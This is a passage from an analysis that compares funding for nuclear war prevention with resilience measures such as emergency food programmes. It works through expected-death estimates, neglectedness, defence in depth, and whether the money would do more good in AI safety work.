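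If the long-term damage from a nuclear war is large, counting it strengthens the case for prevention more than the case for resilience. Preventing a war leaves the chip factories, the alliances and the taboo on nuclear weapons intact, while a food programme would mostly help people in countries that had not been bombed. Denkenberger adds to his argument about export bans that less fighting over food would leave better values to shape AI afterwards. This is possible, but it depends on more steps than the argument for prevention does.

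### Other disasters and lasting benefits

The comparison so far also leaves out the volcanic winters and bad harvests in which emergency foods would help. Denkenberger's version of the model gives a 3% yearly chance of a disaster that cuts the world's food supply by about 10%, and Sandberg's gives 0.9%. The team estimates that such a disaster would kill 500 million people. Using Sandberg's figure, a programme that saved 5% of the victims would prevent 225,000 expected deaths a year. This is the same number as in the nuclear example, so counting these other disasters would double the programme's value.

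The estimate of 500 million deaths is probably too high, because the world could make up a 10% shortfall by wasting less food and feeding less of it to animals. At 100 million deaths, the gain would be 20%. With either figure, the yearly risk of nuclear war no longer cancels out. The lower that risk is, the more the other disasters matter, and the better the food programme compares with prevention.

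Some benefits would also continue after AGI arrives. Suppose a prevention measure takes two years to start and then lasts for 20, AGI arrives after five years, and there is an even chance that nuclear risk then continues as before. The measure would be useful for three years before AGI and, on average, for half of the 17 years after it. Counting the years after AGI therefore nearly quadruples the measure's expected value, from three useful years to 11.5.

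It is hard to say whether work on prevention or resilience would last longer. Denkenberger assumed that research on emergency foods would stay useful for about 20 years, while Sandberg assumed roughly 75, because industry replaces its equipment slowly. On the prevention side, a treaty can last for decades or end suddenly.

### Prevention, preparation or both

*A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* argues for preventing any use of nuclear weapons, however small. One explosion could lead to a much larger war, and the author thinks nobody can know how likely that is or whether preparations would work. Talking about "small-scale" nuclear war might also weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and money spent on preparing for the worst cases is not available for prevention. The author admits to having intuitively disliked planning for the worst before developing these arguments.

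The point about ignorance is fair, but it applies to prevention too, since the 20% reduction attributed to fail-safe reviews is also a guess that nobody can check. The better argument for prevention is that it relies on fewer assumptions, because it saves the people in the target cities whether or not the climate cools.

The argument for starting with resilience is mostly that it is more neglected than prevention. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* notes that prevention has received decades of work and billions of dollars a year. *Public health and nuclear winter* puts public-health spending on nuclear winter at approximately zero. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that, by 2022, work aimed directly at emergency foods for catastrophes had cost less than $1 million, including volunteers' time. If each doubling of spending in a field does about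 the same amount of good, the next million dollars does far more in a field that has received one million than in one that has received a billion.

However, most of the money for prevention comes from governments, and private donors have cut back. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private donors, decided to leave the field by the end of 2023. A small group that works on prevention questions governments ignore may be as neglected as a food laboratory.

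Supporters of a mixture borrow defence in depth from engineering. A nuclear war can ruin humanity's future only if prevention fails, efforts to contain the war fail, and the survivors can't recover. Denkenberger and colleagues say this usually means funding all three about equally. Ruhl estimates that almost all charitable nuclear spending goes to prevention, so an equal split would move most of that money to containment and recovery.

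An equal split between prevention and resilience makes sense if doubling the money reduces failure by the same proportion in each area, but nobody knows whether it does. Because the model's ranking of the two reverses so easily, a donor could more easily defend paying first for the cheapest steps of both kinds, such as preparing for a fail-safe review and writing national food plans, and deciding on larger sums after seeing the results.

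### Whether to fund AI safety instead

If AGI arrives within a few years and might cause a catastrophe of its own, donors might do more good by moving money from nuclear work to AI safety. But using a model based on the survey answers, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that the first dollars spent on emergency foods would do about 400 times as much for the long-term future as the same money spent on AI safety, and the hundred-millionth dollar about six times as much.

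Those ratios are too high if AI timelines are short. They are based on food research staying useful for an average of 20 years. If it stayed useful for only three, the ratios would fall to about 60 and 0.9. They are also based on a long-term loss from AI of only about 5%. For someone who puts that loss at 25%, the ratios would fall further, to about 12 and 0.2. Cheap first steps on emergency foods would still look worthwhile, but a $100 million programme would not.

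This adjustment favors AI safety in one respect. In the model, each new researcher's whole career costs $6 million, but most of that career would come too late if AGI arrived in five years. AI safety has also attracted far more money since 2022, which should lower the value of each additional dollar.

The two causes also overlap, because an agreement between the United States and China on how to handle AI incidents could make both a nuclear war and an AI disaster less likely. Specialists in submarines or missile warning can't easily become AI researchers, so money is easier to move between the causes than people are.

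Shulman would judge efforts to protect neutral developing countries from nuclear winter mainly by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, comparing the lives saved with the cost, as charity evaluators do for malaria nets. He thinks people who care most about future generations should concentrate on AI and, to a lesser extent, biological threats. He makes an exception for unusually effective ways to prevent a nuclear war, which could be justified both by ordinary cost-benefit analysis and by concern for future generations, but he thinks these are extremely rare. He has favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk work unconnected with AI as on AI.

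The earlier numbers allow an ordinary cost-benefit estimate for prevention. If a nuclear war would kill 10 million people, a $500 million campaign that lowered the risk by 0.045 percentage points would save 4,500 lives on average, at about $111,000 each. If the expected death toll were 1.1 billion, as in the food example, the cost would be about $1,000 per life saved. With the superforecasters' figures, the costs per life saved in these two cases would be about $5.6 million and $50,000.

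The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so a donor who wants to save as many people as possible should fund the campaign only if the more pessimistic forecasts are right. A government would accept a higher cost, since American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost more than $10 million per life saved, and all four figures are below that.
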